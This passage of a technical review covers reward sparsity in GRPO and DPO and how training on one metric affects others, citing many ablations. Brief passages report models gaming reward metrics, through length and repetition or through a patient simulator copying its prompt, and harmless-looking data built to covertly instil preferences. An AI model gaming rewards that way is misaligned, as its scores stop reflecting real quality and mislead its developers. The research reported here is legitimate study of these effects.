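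In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculated the success rate below which most groups give no signal. It is 15.9% with four responses per prompt, 8.3% with eight, 4.2% with 16 and 2.1% with 32. They then trained a 3B coding model with SFT for different lengths of time and ran GRPO from each version with groups of eight, rewarding only programs that passed every test.

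Before GRPO, the version with the most SFT had the highest first-attempt success rate, 18.7%, compared with 15.1% for the version with the least. But during GRPO, its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts peaked at only 48%, compared with 81% for the version with the least SFT. In one run, its first-attempt success rate had fallen to 8.5% by step 50 and 2% by step 200. At 2%, the formula implies that at least 85% of groups gave no signal.

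Sparsity can't have started this decline, because the model began at more than twice the 8.3% threshold. Aphale and Liu attribute it to long SFT, which they say made the model's responses too alike. Sparsity may then have kept the model from recovering. Another of their results shows that a high starting success rate isn't enough. Label smoothing, an SFT technique that spreads some probability over all tokens, raised the starting success rate to 60%, yet the same measure then peaked at only 0.21.

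*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that something besides missing signal can limit a model's learning. With eight responses per prompt, the prompts on which a model improved slowly had mixed groups on an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts it could learn and 5.26 for easy ones. All 156 slow prompts had signal in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them had mixed groups on at least as many steps as the average learnable prompt.

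If reward is rare enough, though, the lack of signal can prevent learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14B model to fix real software bugs, where nearly every group of attempts scored all zeros. After changes that kept the run stable, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. The paper also attributes the failure to the small number of tasks, about 280, and to a reward given only at the end, which couldn't show which of roughly ten commands had mattered.

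### More candidates, or different prompts

The simplest remedy is to sample more. At a 5% success rate, each prompt needs 14 candidates for half of the prompts to give a pair. That would be feasible for simulated pupils, whose turns are only two or three words long, although a judge model would have to score each candidate. But doubling the number of candidates only halves the success rate a model needs. The extra pairs also overlap, since one success among 16 candidates gives 15 pairs with the same winner.

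Lanchantin and colleagues found no gain from sampling more than eight responses per prompt in GRPO, but their model already solved a third of the problems. Extra responses should help more on hard prompts, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes sampling more responses for those prompts instead of the same number for every prompt.

Developers can also skip prompts that give no signal. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups, and reached the same performance in less time. The model still has to generate the discarded responses. With four candidates per prompt and a 5% success rate, filling a batch of 64 takes at least 345 prompts and 1,380 responses on average. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this extra generation by predicting each prompt's difficulty beforehand and keeping only prompts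 of intermediate difficulty.

Skipping groups without signal makes training more efficient, but it can't teach a model to do what it never does. *Reinforce-Ada* points out that dynamic sampling tends to discard the hardest prompts, which concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty. Skipping can also upset the balance between tasks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites earlier work in which the share of groups without signal differed drastically between tasks trained together, so a developer who skips these groups may end up training mostly on the tasks that need it least.

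### Adding a known good response

If the model can't produce a success, the developer may be able to supply one. This is easy in DPO, which doesn't require the responses to come from the model in training. In the simulated-student data, the pupil's real message is a perfect example for every turn, because it makes the pupil's mistake by definition. Pairing it with a candidate that doesn't make the mistake would give an Errors pair wherever the metric applies. Scarlatos and colleagues didn't try this. With such pairs, the model might learn to tell real messages from generated ones by their typos or punctuation and learn little about the mistakes themselves.

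Shen and colleagues describe two variants of GRPO. On difficult prompts, DaGRPO adds good responses from elsewhere to the group. NGRPO instead calculates advantages as if the group also contained a response with the maximum reward. If four responses all score 0, an imaginary fifth with a score of 1 raises the mean to 0.2 and gives each real response an advantage of −0.5. The model then learns to avoid all four but gets no example of what to write instead.

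*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) puts a stronger model's help into the prompt. The smaller model still writes every response it trains on, so it never has to imitate text it would be unlikely to produce.

### Partial credit

A reward can also recognise steps on the way to success. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, did this for programming with a chain of four yes/no rewards, each available only to programs that have earned the one before:

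| Stage reached | Reward for this stage | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Runs without an error | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Passes all tests | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Suppose that one of four programs has a syntax error, one compiles but crashes, and two run but give wrong answers. A reward for passing all tests would give every program zero, and the model would learn nothing. The chain gives them 0, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.35, which become advantages of −1.30, −0.65, +0.97 and +0.97. But once all four programs run and still fail a test, they all score 0.35 and the model again learns nothing, so the chain helps it write programs that run but doesn't help it get from there to passing every test.

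The full reward in *CorrGRPO* also covers format, speed and similarity to a reference solution. Hu and colleagues trained a 0.5B model on this reward with ordinary GRPO and tested it on 228 problems. The share of its programs that ran without an error rose from 61.4% to 87.7% (60 more programs), but the share that passed all tests rose only from 1.75% to 3.07% (three more). They didn't compare the chain with a reward for passing all tests alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the chain contributed.

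*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested partial credit on coding tasks that a model never solved at the start. Training failed when only fully correct programs earned a reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress soon levelled off. Training worked when it began by rewarding the share of tests passed and then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. After the switch, the model suddenly found the key strategy.

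Partial credit seems to help much less when the model can already achieve full success. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning, but the final gain in first-attempt success was about 0.3 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell by about two points.

Correctness already acts as a kind of partial credit for Errors. Where the pupil was wrong, a candidate earns the Correctness reward by being wrong in any way, which is a necessary step towards making the same mistake. Yet the model trained on Correctness had 9 Errors matches, the same number as the SFT model. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that learning when to be wrong helped the model make the same mistakes as the pupil.

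### Sampling from the improving model

Offline DPO takes all its candidates from the SFT model, so successes don't become more common among them during training. If new candidates come from the model as it improves, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% can nearly double the share of prompts that give a preference pair, from 18.5% to 34.4%.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on maths problems with yes/no rewards. The untrained model scored 47.4% on a standard test, offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, and online DPO raised it to 58.7%. Updating the model that writes the candidates only once every 100 training steps worked about as well, at 58.9%. Online sampling did well here, but the model succeeded often from the start. When the reward is rarely earned, training can stall or even make successes rarer, as happened with Aphale and Liu's model.

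### Raising the starting success rate

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task that a 1.5B model never solved in training. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each, to a given endpoint. Ordinary online training, two methods that credit individual reasoning steps and one that encourages varied attempts all failed completely, though all four worked on a small network that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

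The step-by-step rewards failed because they still depended on some attempts succeeding. They measure whether a step makes a correct answer more likely, so if no attempt ever succeeds, every step appears equally useless. When Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger models to judge the steps, more than half of the steps received a signal, but it didn't point the model being trained in a useful direction. That model still failed and often ended up repeating itself.

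Adding an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five points, did work without any change to the training method. Other easier problems taught the model skills that didn't carry over to the full task. It learned to check two branches and stop when there were only two, and to look up the answer without searching when branches were only two points long.

A model simulating a pupil may rarely make the pupil's mistakes because it has too little information about the pupil. On the full test set, GPT-4.1 made the pupil's mistake on 2.2% of the relevant turns with a plain prompt, and on 18.7% when the prompt included a summary of the pupil's behaviour in that same dialogue. At the higher rate, four candidates could give an Errors pair on up to 56% of those turns. However, the summary revealed some of the mistakes, so a real simulator would need to use information from the pupil's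 earlier work.

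## Can side effects between metrics be predicted before training?

A single-metric ablation reveals side effects only after a separate model has been trained on every metric, so a forecast that takes little compute would save a lot of work. Two simple measurements, both available before preference training starts, predicted side effects fairly well on a dataset with human ratings. They failed on a dataset with GPT-4 ratings, partly because the models trained on it wrote long, repetitive answers. Neither measurement predicts how large a side effect will be.

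### Overlapping and opposing metrics

The simplest reason for a side effect is that two metrics measure overlapping things. In the tutoring study, every Errors match is also a Correctness match, so training that produced more Errors matches would also help Correctness. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that an "inherent correlation" of this kind explains some of the side effects they observed.

Two metrics can also rank the same two responses in opposite orders, so that training on one works against the other. With DPO, this effect is easy to calculate for a single pair. Let z be the number inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss, which is positive if the model has moved towards response A and negative if it has moved towards B. If one metric scores A higher, another scores B higher, and both labels go into the training data, the loss on this pair is −log sigmoid(z) − log sigmoid(−z). This is lowest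 at z = 0, where the model hasn't moved from the reference. If three metrics score A higher and one scores B higher, the loss is lowest at sigmoid(z) = 3/4, or z ≈ 1.10, so the model moves towards A.

Yao, Cai and colleagues observed this in *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) with disagreements between people rather than between metrics. They trained two small models with DPO on data containing conflicting opinions. The models' preference for the majority's responses grew during training, while their preference for the minority's responses started negative and fell further.

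### Length as a shared cause

Two largely unrelated metrics can move together if both respond to a third quality. The best-documented example is length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7B models with PPO against learned reward models on three tasks. On open-ended questions, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Gains within bands made up only 2% of the total reward gain on open-ended questions, 27% on a dialogue task and 53% on technical questions. The rest came with the shift towards longer responses.

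Another experiment replaced the learned reward model with a reward for coming close to a target length. Automatic judges preferred responses from the resulting models to the SFT model's in 56% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 63% for models trained with the learned reward. Rewarding length alone improved this measure of quality about as much as a reward meant to capture quality. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the open-ended questions, taking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% of comparisons, although those responses were longer than the ones from the model trained on length.

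Many metrics have this sensitivity. ArmoRM, a reward model from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), rates responses on 19 qualities. Most of these ratings were highly correlated with verbosity. Before combining them, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each, with the multiple chosen to bring the correlation to zero. Checklists have the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which 90.2% of a checklist's weight went to items that a response should contain, and longer responses to the same prompt satisfied more of these items.

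Correcting for length doesn't necessarily remove the side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards the reward model's other flaws. Some corrections also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that state-of-the-art reward models can penalise verbosity, while an older one rewarded it.

DPO can pick up these biases without a reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that DPO can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the winning response in the training data, even one that has nothing to do with why people preferred that response.

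### Broad traits of the model

Scarlatos and colleagues also mention that training on one kind of human behaviour could change seemingly unrelated traits, citing *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers find it by prompting the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They can then strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting the vector. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that researchers can use these vectors to predict and control the personality changes caused by fine-tuning on a narrow task.

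If training on one metric moves a model along such a direction, several other metrics could change at once, even ones that had no influence on the training pairs. Two follow-up studies are relevant to whether these changes can be predicted. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early stages of pretraining still worked on an 8B model after its post-training, so the directions are fairly stable. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) mapped how traits combine. It found that pairs of traits interfered with each other only when steering could change both, and that traits the model showed by default did not change. It is not yet known whether this map still holds after fine-tuning.

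Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a forecast of this general kind. They ran the training examples through a copy of the model that had not been trained on them and averaged the activations at the last token. They then added a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answered test questions, as an imitation of training that takes little compute. The training data looked harmless but came from a process designed to instil a preference, such as a liking for pandas. The table gives the share of answers in which a 14B model named the target of the preference as its favourite animal, leader or place.

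| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Even the good results overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried several multiples and reported the best one. A developer can't choose the multiple this way before training the model. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for DPO.

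Some changes have no particular cause in the data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), traits shifted irregularly even when the researchers fine-tuned models on data generated without any target preference. The more often a model showed a trait at the start, the more that trait fluctuated (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). A fair test of a side effect therefore needs a control run, such as DPO on the same pairs with randomly chosen winners. The tutoring ablation compared its models only with the SFT model, which had no such training.

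### Conflict rate and score correlation

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two measurements that need no preference training.

The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in the training data whose scores on two metrics favor different responses, leaving out pairs tied on either metric. The score correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two metrics' scores on responses from the SFT reference model. The model writes one response to each test prompt, and a reward model scores every response on both metrics. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high if responses that score well on one metric also tend to score well on the other.

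Suppose a dataset has two responses to each of four questions from children, with these invented scores:

| Question | First response: accuracy | First response: clarity | Second response: accuracy | Second response: clarity | Preferred on accuracy | Preferred on clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do bees eat? | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | First | Second |
| Why is the sky blue? | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | First | Second |
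| How do magnets work? | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Second | First |
| What is time? | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Second | Second |

The metrics disagree on three of the four pairs, so the conflict rate is 75%. If the first responses are also the reference model's responses, the correlation between their accuracy and clarity scores is 0.95. The conflict rate suggests that training on accuracy will hurt clarity, but the correlation suggests it will help.

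The correlation is high because some questions are easier than others. The model scores high on both metrics when it explains what bees eat and low on both when it explains time. DPO never compares responses to different prompts, so it can't learn from this pattern. A correlation across prompts can therefore look reassuring even if the metrics rank the two responses in opposite order in almost every training pair.

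*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) counted how often two reward models ranked pairs of responses from the SFT model the same way. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness agreed on 43.6% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) instead finds a direction for each metric in a reward model's activations. It treats two metrics as aligned if the cosine of the angle between their directions is above 0.5, unrelated if between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if below −0.3.

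### A test on seven pairs of objectives

Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other objectives. Four came from HelpSteer, where people rated the responses, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated them. For verbosity, they trained some models to write more and others to write less, which made eight settings. They started from one 7B model per dataset and trained with MODPO, the margin method of Zhou and colleagues. For each setting they trained five or six models, with weights on helpfulness between 0.1 and 0.9.

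Each model responded to 400 prompts twice, and ArmoRM scored the responses. The first set used ordinary decoding, which always chose the most likely next token. The second used repetition control, which penalized repeated tokens and blocked any sequence of four tokens that had already appeared. The last two columns below give the number of models whose mean scores beat the reference model's on both helpfulness and the second objective.

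| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both better, ordinary decoding | Both better, repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.98 | 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Concision (HelpSteer) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
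| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Tsoi and Dönmez count gains more strictly, apparently leaving out those that could be due to chance. With ordinary decoding, they count gains for complexity in two models instead of five, and for concision in none.

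On HelpSteer, the results of ordinary decoding roughly matched what the measurements suggested. With a weight of 0.1, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Concision traded off against helpfulness. At a weight of 0.1 the verbosity score fell from 0.420 to 0.282, but helpfulness fell to 0.573. At 0.8 helpfulness reached 0.696, but the responses were more verbose than the reference model's. The best compromise was at 0.4, where verbosity fell to 0.343 and helpfulness stayed about the same, at 0.628. A high conflict rate evidently doesn't rule out a large gain on one metric with almost no loss on the other.

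Training runs with the same measurements can also have different results. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited training examples to 512 tokens instead of 2,048, they kept only about a third of the HelpSteer pairs. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was still 0.98 and the conflict rate was still 0.02, but both metrics improved in only three of six models.

On UltraFeedback, the forecast failed under ordinary decoding. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.88, yet all 15 models did worse than the reference model on the second objective. Helpfulness also fell in 13 of them, so in those models the two scores moved together, as a high correlation would suggest, but downward.

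### The length and repetition confound

The UltraFeedback models' responses became longer and more repetitive. The trained models averaged between 599 and 972 words per response, compared with 234 for the reference model. The share of responses that repeated a sequence of four words rose from 48% to at least 88%. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings may be partly responsible, because they track length more closely than the human ratings in HelpSteer do. HelpSteer also rates verbosity separately.

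Repetition control cut the average length by 49% on HelpSteer and 59% on UltraFeedback. The HelpSteer scores barely changed on average, but on UltraFeedback helpfulness rose by 0.137 and the second objectives by 0.125. Honesty and instruction-following now improved along with helpfulness at every weight, as expected from their correlations. Truthfulness remained below the reference model's score at every weight, although its correlation was almost as high.

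These results make the correlation look less useful. With repetition control, complexity and greater verbosity both improved together with helpfulness in all six models, although the correlation was near zero for complexity and negative for verbosity. The conflict rate is a better predictor, since truthfulness is the only objective that doesn't fit. But this is very little evidence for a general rule, because only one of the eight conflict rates is high, and it belongs to concision, which is verbosity with the preferences reversed.

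The second round of decoding doesn't show why the UltraFeedback scores had been so low. It changed the wording and content of the responses as well as their length and repetitiveness, and ArmoRM scored both versions. The shorter responses may really have been better, or ArmoRM may penalise repetition more than a person would. Tsoi and Dönmez say that another evaluator would have to decide between these explanations. ArmoRM isn't independent, because its training data include both datasets. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

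Another of their experiments has the same problem. They retrained the reward model for instruction-following on only the conflicting pairs, then on only the non-conflicting pairs, and used each version in MODPO. At a weight of 0.1, the conflicting pairs gave scores of 0.412 for helpfulness and 0.511 for instruction-following, while the non-conflicting pairs gave 0.451 and 0.475. But responses averaged 212 words with the conflicting pairs and 676 with the non-conflicting pairs, so the trade-off may be due to length rather than conflict.

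### Changing the share of conflicting pairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, trained 7B models on equal-sized samples of data in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting. The objectives were correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer, and helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. They used MODPO and DPO soups, the DPO version of Rame and colleagues' weight averaging.

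As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the Pareto front got worse for both methods and both datasets. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, it came close to the performance of the SFT model, so preference training had achieved almost nothing. This may be because two models trained on mostly opposite labels move in mostly opposite directions, and averaging their weights undoes much of the change. The loss was greater for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity.

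Removing conflict also narrowed the range the front covered, so a developer had less room to steer towards one objective or the other. Li and colleagues suspect that their filtering made the data less varied, but there is a simpler reason for DPO soups. If no pairs conflict, both objectives give every pair the same label, so the two models train on identical data and differ only by chance. Mixing them in different proportions then changes almost nothing.

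This is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison between datasets, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of conflict. In a non-conflicting pair, one response is better on both objectives, so the difference in quality may be larger and the label more reliable. Some of the damage that Li and colleagues attribute to conflict could come from the conflicting pairs being less informative.

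Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collect labels one objective at a time, choosing the labels predicted to change the model most, and they keep conflicting pairs. When they excluded those pairs and used the same number of labels on others, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. They point out that a model can't agree with both objectives on a conflicting pair, so it can still learn from at least one of the two labels. Their training method also combines the objectives' gradients in a way designed for conflict, which may explain why conflicting pairs helped their models but hurt those of Li and colleagues.

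The training method can reverse the result. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares several methods on examples where the preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagree. Ordinary DPO on both objectives reduced helpfulness from 0.580 to 0.340 and honesty from 0.304 to 0.073, while MODPO raised them to 0.613 and 0.339. A conflict rate can't predict both outcomes, so any forecast has to account for the method.

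### Existing responses and trained responses

Both of Tsoi and Dönmez's measurements use responses that exist before preference training, but training changes which responses the model writes. For example, helpfulness and honesty may be correlated among answers of around 200 words, but that is little evidence of how they relate in rambling 900-word answers, which the reference model seldom writes.

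Conflict between metrics can also change during training. *GD²PO* (2026) tracked it during online reinforcement learning. For some models, conflicts were common early on and quickly became rarer, while for others they lasted longer or peaked later. Conflicts between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout. A developer could periodically repeat the measurement on new responses, which takes less compute than a full ablation but is no longer a forecast made before training.

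The conflict rate and correlation between two metrics are the same in both directions, so neither can predict side effects that depend on which metric is trained. In the tutoring ablation, training on Acts raised Correctness, but training on Correctness lowered Acts. If that difference isn't due to chance, predicting it would require other information, such as how many pairs each metric produces.

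### Knowledge and Correctness

Scarlatos and colleagues were surprised that training on either Knowledge or Correctness lowered the other metric, though the drops may be due to chance. Knowledge relies on a model that predicts pupils' correct answers, so a simulated pupil who is right whenever the real pupil is right should tend to score well on both.

If the effect is real, it could come from the metrics having opposite preferences, but not from overlap between them, which should make them rise together. In the fractions example, Correctness scores the answer "5/8" higher than the full solution, while Knowledge does the reverse. This one pair shows that conflicts happen, but not how often. Scarlatos and colleagues don't report a conflict rate, though they could calculate one from the candidates they already scored. Length is a less likely cause because the simulated turns are so short.

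Training may also change a broad trait, and there is weak evidence of this in the ablation. The runs on Knowledge, cosine similarity and tutor response all lowered Correctness and raised the number of Errors matches. This would happen if the simulated pupil had become more likely to give wrong answers, because it would match the real pupil more often when the real pupil was wrong and less often when the real pupil was right. The numbers are too small to establish this, and the persona-vector research doesn't test it because it involved different traits and a different kind of training. Counting the right and wrong answers in each model's output would be a simple first check.

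## Do other models and tasks show the same side effects?

In experiments on images, speech, conversation and reasoning, training on one metric also changed others, sometimes by a lot. Results differ on whether a combined reward works better than single-metric rewards, and it did so mainly in studies that were proposing one.

### Four metrics for generated images

The experiment most like the tutoring ablation used an image generator. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, separately on each of four metrics. HPS and PickScore are models that predict which image people would prefer. CLIP measures how well the image fits the prompt, and Aesthetic measures how attractive it looks.

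The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each fine-tuned model beat the original, so 50 means no change. The last column is the mean of the other four.

| Trained on | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.9 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 14.5 | 52.7 |
| CLIP | 11.4 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 47.9 |
| PickScore | 80.5 | 58.2 | 43.8 | 47.8 | 57.6 |
| Aesthetic | 52.2 | 26.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 48.2 |
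| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 | 62.3 |

Among the single-metric runs, only the HPS run did best on the metric it was trained on, just as only the Correctness run did in the tutoring study. On CLIP, the PickScore run beat the CLIP run by just one of the 297 test prompts that the percentages imply. But the PickScore run lost to the original model on PickScore itself, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in 20.

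Some side effects ran mostly in one direction. Training on CLIP sharply lowered the HPS win rate, while training on HPS barely changed the CLIP win rate. These win rates can make a side effect look bigger than it is, because they measure how often one model wins, not by how much. A slight loss of attractiveness in nearly every image could produce the 14.5% in the first row.

Tamboli and colleagues' plain-aggregation baseline added up the raw scores and treated the image with the higher total as preferred. On every metric, the resulting model scored lower than the best single-metric run, and its mean was below those of the HPS and PickScore runs. They attribute this to the metrics' different scales, which let some scores dominate the total. Normalising the scores before adding them gave a higher mean than training on any single metric, but the model still scored lower than the original on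 CLIP. The majority vote that Tamboli and colleagues propose scored higher than both sums on all four metrics.

### Spoken questions

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a 2B model to answer questions about audiobook recordings. They ran GRPO separately with each of five rewards that measure the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. BLEU rewards matching sequences of words, ROUGE-L rewards matching words in the same order, and METEOR rewards matching words, including close variants. The other two, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, gave results much like ROUGE-L's.

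| Trained on | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.74 | 51.26 | 53.01 |
| BLEU | **44.90** | 64.88 | 68.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.95 | **65.44** | 59.27 |
| METEOR | 37.69 | 62.63 | **70.25** |

Here each of the five runs scored higher than the others on the metric it was trained on. Elmakies and colleagues write that this usually came with lower scores on other metrics, especially BLEU. Those scores were lower only in comparison with the other runs, since every run beat the untrained model on every metric.

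Nothing got worse probably because the model had never trained on spoken questions, so almost any reward for resembling the reference answer would teach it something about the task. The tutoring runs began after SFT, which had already made the easy gains. SFT on the spoken questions, without GRPO, scored 40.88 on BLEU and 64.64 on METEOR. The ROUGE-L run scored lower on both, so it looks harmful when compared with that model.

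BLEU was the best all-round reward. The model trained on it scored within 1.8 points of the best result on every metric, while training on any other metric gave a BLEU score at least six points lower. Elmakies and colleagues left combinations of rewards for future work, so their results don't show whether an average would have done better than BLEU alone.

### Conversations with a goal

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did test an average. Its 7B model plays a character with a private goal, such as getting a good price, in a conversation with another model. The researchers first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then trained it with GRPO on rewards for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge. GPT-4o scored the resulting conversations on 14 difficult scenarios, each with ten pairs of characters.

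| Trained on | Relationship | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.49 | 3.37 | 6.76 |
| Relationship | **3.61** | 4.92 | 7.24 |
| Knowledge | 2.56 | **6.06** | 6.93 |
| Goal | 2.49 | 4.94 | 7.21 |
| Average of the three | 3.41 | 5.53 | **7.81** |

None of the single rewards lowered any of these three scores. Rewarding the relationship improved the goal score slightly more than rewarding the goal did. Rewarding the average achieved about four-fifths of the best single-reward gains on relationship and knowledge, and more than twice the best single-reward gain on the goal. Averaging worked much better here than in the tutoring study.

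Yu and colleagues suggest that using several dimensions makes the learned reward model more robust, which keeps training from overfitting to it. They found that the improvement held with five different judge models, but it was much smaller with human raters. The raters gave the model trained on the goal alone 5.80 and the model trained on the average 5.89, a gap of 0.09, compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for the reward model, so part of the advantage may reflect GPT-4o's own preferences.

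Training on a single reward can also produce high scores that mean little. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) trains a small model to play a patient with a substance use disorder. One reward encourages the model to draw on a description of the patient's thinking, another to address the counsellor's question, and a third to keep to a target length. Each reward worked as intended on its own metric, but the very high overlap scores came from copying the prompt word for word, which no real patient would do.

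### Accuracy and format

In reasoning tasks, developers often add a reward for correct formatting to one for correct answers. Tang, Gaoyang and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards separately in *Chart Deep Research in LVLMs via Parallel Relative Policy Optimization*. The paper is mainly about charts, but this ablation used Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams.

| Reward | Accuracy | Response length |
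|---|---|---|
| Format alone | 36.17% | 328 |
| Accuracy alone | 44.46% | 350 |
| Sum of both | 42.02% | 356 |
| Accuracy first, then format | 43.74% | 274 |
| Format first, then accuracy | 44.79% | 303 |

The sum did worse than accuracy alone by 2.44 percentage points. Tang and colleagues explain this as interference, in which the two reward signals cancel each other out. A group of four answers illustrates how that could happen in GRPO. Suppose that each reward is worth 1 point:

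| Answer | Advantage, accuracy alone | Advantage, sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | +1 | +1.41 |
| Correct, badly formatted | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formatted | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | −1 | −1.41 |

When the rewards are summed, the model learns nothing from the two middle answers, although one is correct and the other is wrong. This problem should be temporary because formatting is usually easy to learn, and once every answer in a group is well formatted, the format reward cancels out and only accuracy matters. The damage would last only if formatting stayed unreliable or the model picked up bad habits early, as happened with short, neatly formatted wrong answers in Yuan and colleagues' run.

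The sequential runs suggest that format and accuracy are compatible aims. Training on format first and accuracy second gave about the same accuracy as training on the accuracy reward alone, with shorter responses. If training on the sum of the two rewards did cause harm, the harm came more from adding them together than from pursuing both aims.

Summing the rewards may not have done harm. Geometry3K's standard test set has about 600 problems, so the 2.44-point difference would be roughly 15 problems, and Tang and colleagues give no error bars for the comparison. They also don't report how often each model used the right format, which was half of what the sum was meant to achieve.

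A format reward can also help accuracy. In *DeepDive* (2025), a model that searches the web for answers barely improved without a strict format reward, staying near 8% on a sample of 266 hard questions. With the reward, accuracy rose steadily and stayed about two points higher throughout training. The effect probably differs from the one in geometry because a search agent has to write its commands correctly to get any results, whereas a geometry answer can be right in any layout.

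### Other reasoning and writing tasks

Three language-model studies from 2026 found that rewards complemented each other:

- *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) covers tasks that require finding the best explanation for some evidence. Adding a reward for covering the evidence, or one for linking it to the explanation in the right direction, improved accuracy over a correctness reward alone. With all three, a 4B model reached 52.1%, compared with 50.3% and 50.2% for the two partial combinations.
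- *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) used one reward for getting the parts of an answer right and another for putting them together correctly. The combination beat either reward alone. The reward for structure also improved the parts about as much as the reward meant for them.
- *GrammarRL* (2026) mixed two rewards for a 1B model in different proportions. On all three tasks, at least one mixture beat both single rewards, but the best proportion varied. Choosing the best of several mixtures after seeing the results gives mixing an advantage that a developer wouldn't have beforehand.

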